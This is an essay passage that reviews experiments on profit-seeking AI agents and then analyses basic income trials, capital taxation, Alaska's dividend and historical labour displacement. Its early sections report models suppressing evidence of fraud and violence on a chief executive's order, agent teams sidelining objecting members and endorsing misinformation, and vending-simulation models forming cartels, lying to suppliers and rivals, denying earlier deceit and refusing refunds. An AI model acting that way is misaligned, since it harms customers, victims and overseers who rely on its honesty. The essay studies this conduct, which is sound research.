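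In So's view, the models were doing more than following instructions, since an equally forceful instruction to prioritise safety had no effect. But perhaps the models already treated safety as a goal, so naming it added nothing. It is also unclear how many of the dismissals were mistakes, because So chose reports that a competent reviewer could have either dismissed or escalated. The profit mandate affected only these close calls. When a report described an obvious danger, such as an immediate breach of fire safety, every model escalated it whatever its goal.

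### Covering up for the company

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) presents a clear-cut case of wrongdoing. An AI agent monitors staff messages at a fictional financial company. The messages contain evidence of fraud and of violence against an employee who had discovered the fraud, and the chief executive tells the agent to delete that evidence. Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models in January 2026.

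The agent suppressed the evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those it first reasoned explicitly about the wrongdoing it was hiding. It refused, or at least did not help, in 39 runs and tried to get help for the victim in the other 16. Seven models suppressed the evidence in every run. Four never did: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 suppressed it in all ten of its runs, while GPT-5.2 sought help in all ten. Google's newer model did little better than its older one, suppressing the evidence in nine runs rather than ten.

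It is hard to say how much of this was due to the profit goal. The instructions named profitability as the agent's primary goal, but they also told it to obey the chief executive and to delete messages that could expose the firm to legal liability. Rivasseau did not run a version without the profit goal, and an agent that simply followed orders would have produced the same results. Many agents cited profitability or liability as their reason, but Rivasseau had added the instruction about liability after a model cited it in an early trial, so later models may have been repeating what they had read.

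The experiment is more useful as evidence about obedience, which matters to the fear of automated coups. Most of these models carried out an order that a human clerk might have refused, but GPT-5.2 consistently refused it.

Even the refusals are hard to interpret. When Rivasseau asked the four resistant models whether they were in a test, Claude Sonnet 4 always answered yes, and GPT-5.2 did so in seven runs out of ten. The question itself may have prompted those answers. Small changes in the story also affected whether models refused. GPT-4.1 refused when the chief executive openly confessed to murder, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes complied when the signs of harm were subtler.

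### Teams of agents

A company that relied on AI for most of its work would probably use many agents with different jobs. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared such teams with single agents built on the same model. In each of 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with the interests of outsiders. Ten tasks were based on real cases brought by American regulators, and in these the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. One client, for instance, was a regional bank that wanted to grow, a task based on the lender Countrywide Financial, which had grown by discriminating between borrowers. The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more readers. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening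 reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

On a scale from 0 to 1, consultancy teams using Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than single agents for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics, measured as keeping to the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. Some of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, but over three-quarters of it remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

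A manager agent divided the work into narrow tasks, so no agent had to choose the harmful plan as a whole. An agent that only prepared financial projections, for example, had little reason to think about who might suffer. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the other agents ignored their objections and then stopped including the agents who had raised them in emails. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed spreading as much misinformation as possible. A second agent, which had written a more balanced program, approved the proposal without comment.

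People in companies also ignore colleagues who object, but a person can then resign, go to a journalist or call a regulator. An AI agent whose colleagues stop emailing it has these options only if somebody provides them.

The gap between teams and single agents depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues mostly found no gap with OpenAI's models. This is hardly reassuring for GPT-4.1, because its single agents and teams both scored low on ethics. Every team and single agent had a business goal, so the experiment shows how dividing up work affects the pursuit of that goal, but not what the agents would have done without it.

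### A simulated year in business

These experiments each give an agent one assignment. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, instead had a series of models each run a simulated vending machine for a year. A model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with complaints. Its score is the money it has at the end. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

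Deception appeared as the models improved. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so. Its successor, Opus 4.7, behaved similarly.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, still joined cartels, though less often, and that the testers found none of the earlier deception. It also earned much less, mostly because it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, often left its machine nearly empty, and charged too much. Its weaker bargaining, which led it to pay suppliers about twice as much, is the only one of these problems that could plausibly be a cost of honesty. When Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest scheme, it generally did so for fear of punishment,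 while an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons.

The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model that started cartels. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It gained little from the cartels and finished behind both rivals. It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

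*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July 2026 game that shows how cartels formed and broke down. The models were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that nobody should sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Customers in these games nearly always choose the cheapest machine. At $2.15, three sellers sharing 300 customers a day would each make $65, but one that undercut the others by a cent could make $192. Claude Opus 5 sold no water the next day. When it matched Sol's new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

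Opus 5 soon behaved worse than Sol. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over six games, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing might violate American competition law, but later proposed similar schemes. It refunded customers a total of $8.54 over the six games.

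These kinds of misconduct have different victims. A cartel makes customers pay more, and a seller that refuses refunds keeps money it owes them. Breaking a price agreement betrays the other sellers, but it usually makes drinks cheaper. Counting a model's broken promises is therefore a poor way to measure how much it harms the public.

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared newer models. The earnings below are averages for models trading alone, but the descriptions of conduct also use results from the Arena.

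| Model | Money after one year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

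Lying sometimes saved money. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 each for soft drinks when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the false price, saving Opus 26 per cent. But GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied. Skill at running the business evidently mattered more than willingness to cheat, though Astra might have earned even more if it had also cheated.

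Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, came only twelfth. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports Andon Labs' explanation that the model recognised the test and recalled the research paper describing it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as possible exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

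Such suspicion makes the experiments weaker evidence of how models would behave in a real shop. A model that believes nobody is real may cheat more freely. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Another model may behave unusually well because it thinks its developer is watching.

Real trading would avoid part of this problem. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models devise real businesses and compete to make the most profit. So far the businesses have had very few customers. One selling funeral programmes has made two sales and lost $503, and a Christmas business has made four sales and lost $177. Companies in trouble may be the ones to watch, however. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small firms run by AI agents, and many of the firms went bankrupt. In the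 simulation, pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents used, and agents often chose harmful ones, including illegal trade on hidden websites.

### From a vending machine to an economy

None of these experiments tests an agent whose customers have nowhere else to go, as would be the case if a few AI-run companies controlled a country's food. Customers of an unfair vending machine can walk to a shop, which limits the harm. The closest test is the agent's choice about refunds, but a refund is money the seller already owes, and nobody in the simulations asks for food they can't pay for.

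The invented firms also face almost no legal constraints. Managers in the Arena answered every complaint by saying they might or might not act on it, and never did. Real companies face fines and lawsuits, and their executives can go to prison. Opus 4.8 avoided some schemes because of the risk of punishment, so credible penalties might make a profit-seeking system behave much better, but only while governments could still enforce them against the companies that owned the AI.

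Training matters at least as much as the instructions. In Rivasseau's experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 had the same instructions and did opposite things. Within about four months, Anthropic's models became less deceptive with Opus 4.8, became more deceptive with Fable 5 and Opus 5, and stopped joining cartels with Opus 5.5. Telling an AI to make money therefore doesn't inevitably harm outsiders, and developers can reduce the harm. But they can also fail to, and a company that buys AI can choose among suppliers.

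Whether companies would choose honest systems depends on how much profit they would lose by doing so. The September results are encouraging because the most profitable model was also the one that never lied. But if several models became equally good at buying, pricing and keeping machines full, those that cheated could earn the most. Companies that looked only at profit would then choose a model that cheated, unless fines and lost customers made cheating unprofitable.

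Better conduct by AI systems would not affect the weaker half of premise 4. An honest, law-abiding AI could still close a town's last bakery because nobody there had any money. It would reopen the bakery if the government gave people enough money to buy bread.

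## Cash-transfer trials and the cost of supporting everyone

Whether governments could keep people out of destitution by sending them money depends on whether cash helps the people who get it, whether a country could afford to pay everyone, and whether the payments would last. Trials of cash payments mainly provide evidence on the first question. The second is mostly a matter of arithmetic and tax. The best evidence on the third comes from Alaska, which has sent its residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

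### What people do with the money

The most thorough American trial ran from November 2020 to October 2023. Two nonprofits gave $1,000 a month, without conditions, to 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas, while a randomly selected control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the $1,000 payments raised it by about 40 per cent. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments because Sam Altman thought AI might make some form of basic income necessary.

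The recipients worked slightly less. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the payments lowered labour-market participation by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar the household received, its other income fell by 29 cents. Recipients used the extra time mostly for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and they were not significantly more likely to complete a degree.

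If machines did the work, it would hardly matter that people worked less when paid unconditionally, which is the usual objection to such payments. The effects on recipients' lives matter more, and they were mixed. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that stress fell and food security improved a great deal in the first year, but both gains then faded. By the end, recipients were no better able to meet their food needs than the control group. Their physical health did not improve, though three years is a short time to look for changes in people whose average age was 30. Recipients spent about $20 more a month on medical care. OpenResearch, the nonprofit research lab behind the trial, also found that parents spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely.

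Incomes rose in both groups during the trial, and most people in the control group could buy food without the $1,000, so the fading gains don't show that cash fails to feed people. Someone with no wages would depend on the payment for food.

This was one of at least 122 American pilots that paid a total of $481 million to about 41,000 people between 2017 and 2025. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviewed the 30 that assigned people at random and published results on employment. On average, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest pilots they lowered it by 3.2 points. The large pilots deserve more weight. Half of the 30 paid 151 people or fewer, and a typical pilot lost touch with over a third of its participants, who may have fared differently from those who stayed.

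GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, began a much longer trial in rural Kenya. It promised every adult in one group of villages a basic income for 12 years. In a second group, adults got the same payments for only two years. In a third, households got a lump sum worth the same as the two years of payments. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared the villages after about two years, when people in all three groups had received roughly the same amount.

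In villages with the 12-year promise, the number of businesses outside farming rose by 25 per cent, and their profits nearly doubled. People didn't work less overall, but they spent fewer hours on other people's farms and more in their own businesses, mostly in retail. Consumption rose by 5 per cent, nearly all of it food, and far fewer people reported depression.

The two-year payments helped business noticeably less than the 12-year promise, even though both groups had received the same amount by then. People apparently plan differently when they expect an income to continue. The lump sums helped business at least as much as the 12-year promise but improved mental health less than either set of regular payments, perhaps because recipients who had invested the money had nothing to fall back on.

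Some of this success depended on people still being able to earn money from their work. A villager could use her payments to open a shop because no robot-run shop undercut her. In a fully automated economy, the payments could still buy food and relieve anxiety, but recipients would be much less likely to start a business they could live on.

Alaska's dividend is permanent and goes to almost everyone, unlike payments in a trial. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) estimated its effect by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that stood in for Alaska without a dividend. The dividend had no effect on total employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, while residents' extra spending led local businesses to hire more. But the dividend is small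 ($1,606 in 2019), so it can't show what people would do if they received enough to live on.

None of these programmes replaced wages across an economy. Donors paid for the trials in Kenya and in Illinois and Texas, and many American cities used federal pandemic aid for their pilots. Alaska pays its dividend from a fund built on oil money. A national scheme would have to raise the money from people in the same country, whose spending might fall as the recipients' spending rose. It might also push up rents, which payments to 1,000 people scattered over two large states couldn't do.

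### The tax rate that would pay for it

Suppose a government gives everyone $16,000 a year and pays for it with a tax on capital income. The rate it needs is

tax rate = payment per person ÷ (capital share × output per person)

American output is roughly $90,000 per person. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share of income has risen to as much as 44 per cent in American business outside farming but is lower in the economy as a whole, so 40 per cent is a reasonable round figure.

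| Output per person | Capital share | Tax rate on capital income |
|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 40% | 44% |
| $90,000 | 44% | 40% |
| $90,000 | 100% | 18% |
| $900,000 | 100% | 1.8% |

The shift from wages to profits creates the need for support but also makes that support easier to fund. At today's output, the whole scheme would cost about $5.4 trillion a year, or 18 per cent of everything Americans produce. If the payment stayed the same, economic growth would quickly reduce that share.

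The rates in the table are too low for two reasons. First, owners must spend part of their capital income replacing worn-out equipment. If this takes $15,000 of the $36,000 per person that capital now earns, the tax on the rest has to be 76 per cent instead of 44. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30 per cent of their value a year, so this cost could grow. Second, governments must also pay for courts, schools and hospitals, which they now fund partly by taxing wages. If those services cost another 20 per cent of output, a country without wages would need to tax capital income at 38 per cent, before allowing for the replacement of equipment.

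Other adjustments lower the cost. The payment could replace some existing benefits, and the government could recover it from people who don't need it. A smaller payment might also be enough to prevent hunger. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) reports that the average return to labour in rich countries has grown to about 20 times what people need for bare subsistence, although renting a flat in an American city now costs far more than it did in the eighteenth century.

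Funding such payments would be much harder for the world as a whole. World output is only about $14,000 per person a year, so no tax could fund $16,000 for everyone today. Paying everyone $3 a day would cost about 8 per cent of world output, but most of the money would have to cross borders.

### If rents rise or capital leaves

The payment has to keep up with the price of what people need. If food and housing take half of the $16,000 and their prices double before the economy grows, the payment has to rise to $24,000, and the tax rate in a country without wages rises from 18 to 27 per cent. If output and the price of food and housing both rise tenfold while other prices stay the same, people need $88,000, and the rate is 9.8 per cent instead of the 1.8 per cent it would be if no prices had risen. If the price of everything people need rose as fast as the economy grew, growth wouldn't lower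 the rate at all.

The payments themselves might push up the price of land. In the Kenyan trial, the money amounted to about 15 per cent of a village's usual spending, similar to an American payment of 18 per cent of output. Banerjee and colleagues found that households' estimates of their land's value rose by more than the money they had received. New buildings explain part of the rise, but people probably also thought they could sell the same land for more. The researchers found no clear change in consumer prices, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Higher land prices benefit villagers who own their plots, but American tenants could lose much of their payments to their landlords.

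Capital can also move to a country with lower taxes. Suppose each percentage point of tax drives away 1 per cent of the capital income a government could otherwise tax. A rate of 50 per cent would then raise the most money. With a capital share of 40 per cent, that is only $9,000 per person, so no rate would fund the full payment. If all income went to capital, a rate of 23 per cent would be enough.

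Trammell and Patel expect capital to become more mobile. Owners rarely ship a factory abroad, but they can build the next one there. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. At a return of 5 per cent, the lower-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At a return of 100 per cent, this will take less than a year. Factories that need no skilled workers could also go almost anywhere, including international waters and space.

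Governments have sometimes forced tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America if they hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Such threats work because most havens are small. In an automated economy, a haven that attracted enough machines might outgrow all the countries trying to punish it.

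### The dispute over taxing capital

Trammell and Patel still want a steeply progressive tax on capital in every country. They argue that redistribution should become easier in some ways, because governments would no longer have to let people keep large earnings to encourage hard work, and because voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Taxing capital itself, rather than what its owners earn or spend, would spread power as well as income. They especially favour taxing large inheritances, because this should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. Around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer.

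Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that such a tax would fall on workers. Savers put off spending only if they expect a certain return, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year. If a tax takes part of that return, they save less and firms build fewer machines. The scarcity of machines raises the return before tax until savers again get what they require after tax. In the long run, owners bear none of the tax, while workers have fewer machines to work with and earn less.

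A small example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose each worker's output is the square root of the number of machines she has, she and the machines' owners split the output equally, and savers require a 5 per cent return after tax. Without a tax, she has 100 machines, output is 10 and her wage is 5. With a 50 per cent tax on capital income, savers need 10 per cent before tax, so she ends up with 25 machines, output of 5 and a wage of 2.5. The tax raises 1.25. Even if the government gives her all of it, she has 3.75, less than the 5 she earned without the tax.

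Albrecht adds that the damage is greater when machines can easily replace workers, because firms then cut back further on machines when their cost rises. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still save less. Trammell and Patel's prediction of inequality therefore assumes that capital grows readily, while their tax proposal assumes that it stays fixed.

This is a good argument against using the tax to help workers while wages still matter, but a weaker one about destitution. In the example, the tax makes the average worker poorer, but a person who has already lost her job goes from nothing to whatever share of the 1.25 the government gives her. If wages have nearly vanished everywhere, the tax can't lower them much further.

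Growth would then be slower, and Trammell and Patel concede that the slowdown would be worse than under today's capital taxes. If capital earns 20 per cent a year and owners reinvest four-fifths of that income, the economy grows 19-fold in 20 years. If the income is taxed at 18 per cent and recipients spend all the revenue, the economy grows about 12-fold. The loss is large, but people without wages would be far better off with the tax.

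Albrecht also doubts that wages would fall to zero as a share of income. Rapid progress makes last year's machines obsolete. If machines lose 30 per cent of their value a year and investors want 3 per cent for waiting, capital must return about 33 per cent, before allowing for wear. If returns fell below that, capital would stop accumulating, perhaps when its share of income was 70 or 80 per cent. At 75 per cent, the $16,000 payment would take 24 per cent of capital income, and the government could still tax the remaining wages.

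### Other ways to raise the money

A flat tax on consumption avoids much of Albrecht's objection. It takes the same fraction of spending whether people spend now or later, so it gives them no reason to save less. Trammell and Patel accept this but point out that the tax would still let ownership become ever more concentrated. That matters less if the aim is only to prevent destitution. A bigger difficulty is that owners might spend very little. At today's output, if a country without wages reinvested 80 per cent of what it produced, total consumption would be $18,000 per person, and the payment alone would take up nearly nine-tenths of that. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become more important at first but to prove inadequate if AI systems use a growing share of resources. Governments might then have to tax the AI systems.

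Taxes on land and other natural resources can't drive land abroad or reduce its supply. But they can't raise more than those resources earn, which Trammell and Patel put at about 5 per cent of world income. In the United States, that share would be $4,500 per person. Trammell and Patel conclude that such taxes can't contain inequality, but guaranteeing a minimum income takes less money. Once output had grown about fourfold, a tax that took nearly all of this income would pay for the $16,000. It would also raise more if scarce land pushed up rents, which is when tenants would need a larger payment.

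A tax on computing, or on tokens as *Position* proposed, would raise more money as AI use grew, and computing and tokens would be easier to measure than profit. But the tax would also make AI medical advice and teaching more expensive for poor people, and companies could avoid it by running their computers in another country. A high tax would therefore need almost as much international cooperation as a tax on capital.

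A public wealth fund pays people from the returns on shares and other property that the state owns. To pay every American $16,000 a year, it would need about $109 trillion at a 5 per cent return, or about $27 trillion at 20 per cent. A state that starts early can buy shares while it still collects taxes on wages, and the fund will grow with the companies that replace the workers. If it waits, it will have to take the shares or buy them at prices that already reflect the companies' profits.

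Altman's 2021 plan would tax the value of large American companies and of land at 2.5 per cent a year. Companies would pay in shares and landowners in money, and every adult citizen would get an equal part of both. The tax would take half the return on capital that earns 5 per cent a year, but an eighth if it earns 20 per cent. Altman estimated that the plan could pay each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade, assuming company and land values roughly doubled.

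AI companies could also commit in advance to donate part of any profits large enough to be a substantial fraction of world output, an arrangement that researchers led by Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2020 as a "windfall clause". A company gives up little by promising this while such profits are improbable, and the donations could reach people in countries that have no AI companies to tax. But if a company earned $1 trillion in a year and gave away a fifth of it, each person in the world would get about $25. Only profits many times larger than any company has ever made could support everyone, and a company that large might be hard to hold to its promise.

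Few of these ideas have become law. Anthropic's list of policy options from October 2025 included public wealth funds and taxes on computing or tokens, but no government pays its citizens a living income from the profits of AI. The closest American measure to shares for every citizen is a law of July 2025, under which the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5 per cent, the account would hold about $2,400 when the child turned 18 and could yield $120 a year. At 20 per cent, it would hold $26,600 and could yield $5,300 a year. Even the higher figure wouldn't cover the cost of living unless prices had fallen, and today's adults get nothing.

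### How Alaska cut its dividend

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other mineral revenue into a Permanent Fund. They wanted to save for the future and to keep politicians from wasting the large oil revenue they expected. The state can invest the fund's principal but can't spend it without another amendment.

The amendment did not give the dividend the same protection. A law set the total payout at 10.5 per cent of the fund's net income over five years, or about half of an average year's income, to be divided equally among eligible residents. The legislature followed this formula for over three decades. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker faced a large budget deficit and vetoed about half of the $1.36 billion that lawmakers had approved for dividends. Each recipient got $1,022, about half of what they had expected.

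A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the constitution allowed the dividend to go out automatically, without a yearly vote. Justice Daniel Winfree rejected this argument for the Alaska Supreme Court in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). He wrote that the amendment set aside money going into the fund but not the income coming out. According to the Peninsula Clarion's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker’s veto of PFD funds*, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

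The dividend has competed badly. The Chilkat Valley News reports that the formula is still in the law, but lawmakers have chosen the amount themselves since 2016. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed the full dividend in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature rejected it every time, according to the Juneau Independent. The formula would have given each eligible Alaskan roughly $3,800 in 2026, according to the Miami Herald, but the budget the state House passed 21 to 19 provided a $1,000 dividend and $200 towards energy costs. In White (2026), *How to make the most of this year’s $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, a financial adviser suggests saving a third of it, spending a third and splurging the rest, but a person living on the dividend would need all of it for basic expenses.

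Alaskans lost most of the formula's value even though nearly every voter received the payment and could notice the cut. The fund now pays for 50 to 60 per cent of the state's operations in an ordinary year, so a larger dividend means less money for schools or new taxes. Votes still gave some protection. The dividend has never disappeared, and since 2020 lawmakers have made it larger in election years. But those voters also had wages, so the state could cut their dividend without leaving most of them hungry. They might fight much harder for a payment that was their only income, though they would also have less money to fight with.

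Even in a rich state like Alaska, the fund is far too small to pay everyone a living income. The $2.47 billion cost of a full dividend in 2026 implies about 650,000 recipients. The $83 billion fund is worth about $128,000 for each of them, so withdrawing 5 per cent a year would provide $6,400 each. That would cover two-fifths of the $16,000, but only if Alaska spent the whole withdrawal on dividends and none of it on services.

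### Making support harder to withdraw

A payment is least protected when it depends on a yearly budget vote. Overriding an Alaska governor's veto of spending takes three-quarters of the state's 60 legislators, so a governor and 16 legislators can cut the dividend. Amending the state constitution takes two-thirds of both chambers and a majority of voters, so a constitutional right to a payment would be much harder to remove, provided courts could still make the government obey.

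How well an amendment protected the dividend would depend heavily on its wording. In 2022 a state House committee adopted as its working draft an amendment that would have required lawmakers to pay a dividend under a formula set by ordinary law, which they could have changed by passing another law. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for a larger dividend, argues in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment* (2026) that the constitution itself should reserve half of each year's withdrawal from the fund for residents. This would pay about 29 per cent less than the present formula from 2028 to 2036, but residents would actually receive it. The incoming governor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, plans to amend the fund's rules and has said he would consider protecting the dividend as part of a broader deal.

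A fixed share of a fund can still be too little to live on. If food prices doubled while the fund earned nothing, people with a right to half of the withdrawal could buy only half as much food as before. A right to a certain standard of living would protect them better in that case, but a government without enough revenue would be more likely to fail to honor it.

Direct ownership is harder still to withdraw. A government can cut a dividend in its budget, but to take people's shares it has to confiscate them or tax them heavily, and each owner can defend their claim in court. Shareholders can also live where they like, unlike people whose only support is a bed in state housing. But owners can sell or lose their shares, and children born after the government distributes them get none unless it issues more.

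A public fund could avoid some of these losses by giving every resident, including each newborn, an equal share that nobody could sell. The constitution could require the fund to pay its income directly to the shareholders, keeping it out of the yearly budget. Alaska's constitution protected the principal of its fund but let politicians control the income, and they took most of what residents were due under the formula.

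## Historical cases of economies and states that needed fewer workers

No country has yet had a population whose work was worth nothing, so every precedent matches only part of the argument. American horses lost nearly all their work, but they could not own anything or vote. English handloom weavers lost their trade while other trades were growing. Rulers of oil states can pay their bills without taxing their people, although they still employ many of them. Alaska cut a payment to people who could still earn a living. In the nineteenth century, people with power gave the vote to people without it, for reasons that may or may not still hold if workers are no longer needed.

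### Horses

For most of the nineteenth century, better transport meant more work for horses. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on LessWrong, gives several examples. A horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, but demand for horses held up because people shipped far more goods once shipping was cheap. Railways ruined the long-distance coaches, and the number running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. An economist in 1900 could have argued, based on decades of evidence, that machines create work for horses.

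The petrol engine ended this. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. Off farms, the number fell faster, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Early tractors could plough but not work between rows of growing crops, so farmers kept horses for the remaining jobs. In 1940, 53 per cent of farms had horses or mules but no tractor, while under 5 per cent had a tractor but no horses or mules. By 1954, 38 per cent relied on tractors alone and 17 per cent on animals alone. A machine that does most of a job can leave plenty of work for decades, and later machines can then take over the rest quickly.

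Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, compared workers with horses in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He argued that a machine could in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions, and that lower pay would only delay this. Cutting a horse's oats could likewise only delay its replacement by a tractor, because engineers can keep improving the tractor but the horse has to eat. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) reported that most economists still rejected the comparison.

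One difficulty with the comparison to horses is that they became cheaper to feed as tractors spread. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which should have helped them to compete. A discussion under *Learning more from horse employment history* suggests that they lost anyway because feed was only part of the cost. Stables, vets and the farmer's time did not get cheaper in the same way. AI, by contrast, might lower the cost of nearly everything a person needs, so human wages could fall a long way before they no longer covered those needs. Land is the most likely exception. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and Olmstead and Rhode calculate that American horses and mules took up 93 million acres in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers had found more profitable uses for the rest. People without property would be in a similar position if the owners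 of machines outbid them for land, as Barnett fears.

The usual reply is that people, unlike horses, own things and vote. Leontief himself wrote that if horses could have joined the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress might have paid to keep 20 million unemployed horses at pasture. He expected people to solve their version of the problem with shorter working hours and payments on top of wages. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee added that people can own capital and revolt. They admitted that ownership was very unequal, with the richest 1 per cent holding 48 per cent of the world's wealth in 2014. Someone who owns nothing would therefore have to rely on voting, revolt or other people's kindness.

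Many farmers showed their old horses some kindness by keeping them after buying a tractor, and in 1940 inspected slaughterhouses took only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. The population shrank largely because farmers had no reason to breed replacements.

Tractors also replaced people. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the labour of at least 1.72 million farm workers, about a quarter of the number then employed. Unlike horses, displaced workers could learn to drive lorries or assemble radios. The comparison with horses was misleading as long as people could move to work that machines couldn't do. AGI, by definition, would leave little such work, and people would then differ from horses mainly in having property and political power.

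### Handloom weavers

*Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) describes how spinning machines supplied Britain with large amounts of cheap cotton yarn from the 1780s. The yarn still had to be woven by hand, so weavers' pay rose well above that of labourers. Their high pay then gave inventors a reason to perfect the power loom. In 1820 handloom weavers still made up 10 per cent of the male workforce, but their earnings were collapsing. Automating one stage of production had raised the value of the next stage, until machines could do that too. Korinek and Suh's model has the same pattern for a whole economy.

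Many weavers stayed in the trade for years while their pay fell, because weaving was what they knew. Others took up machine knitting, which was easy to learn, and their arrival drove down pay there too. The gap between hand and machine was even wider in lacemaking. A woman working by hand could make five meshes of plain net a minute, while the steam-powered machines of the 1850s made 40,000. The price of a square yard fell by 99.5%, from 100 shillings to sixpence. Unemployment figures would not have counted weavers who still had work but earned almost nothing, so people trying to measure the harm from AI should look at pay as well.

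Few weavers could vote, and Parliament rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808. That part of the precedent supports the pessimists, but pay in the cotton mills and on building sites was rising while the weavers' pay fell. Weavers' children could work in those trades, whereas full automation would leave workers no growing trade to enter unless customers wanted people to do the work.

### Engels' pause and why it ended

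Average wages barely grew for decades during industrialisation, though they did not collapse. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the episode after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. A weaver who was 20 in 1800 would have been 60 before faster wage growth began. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

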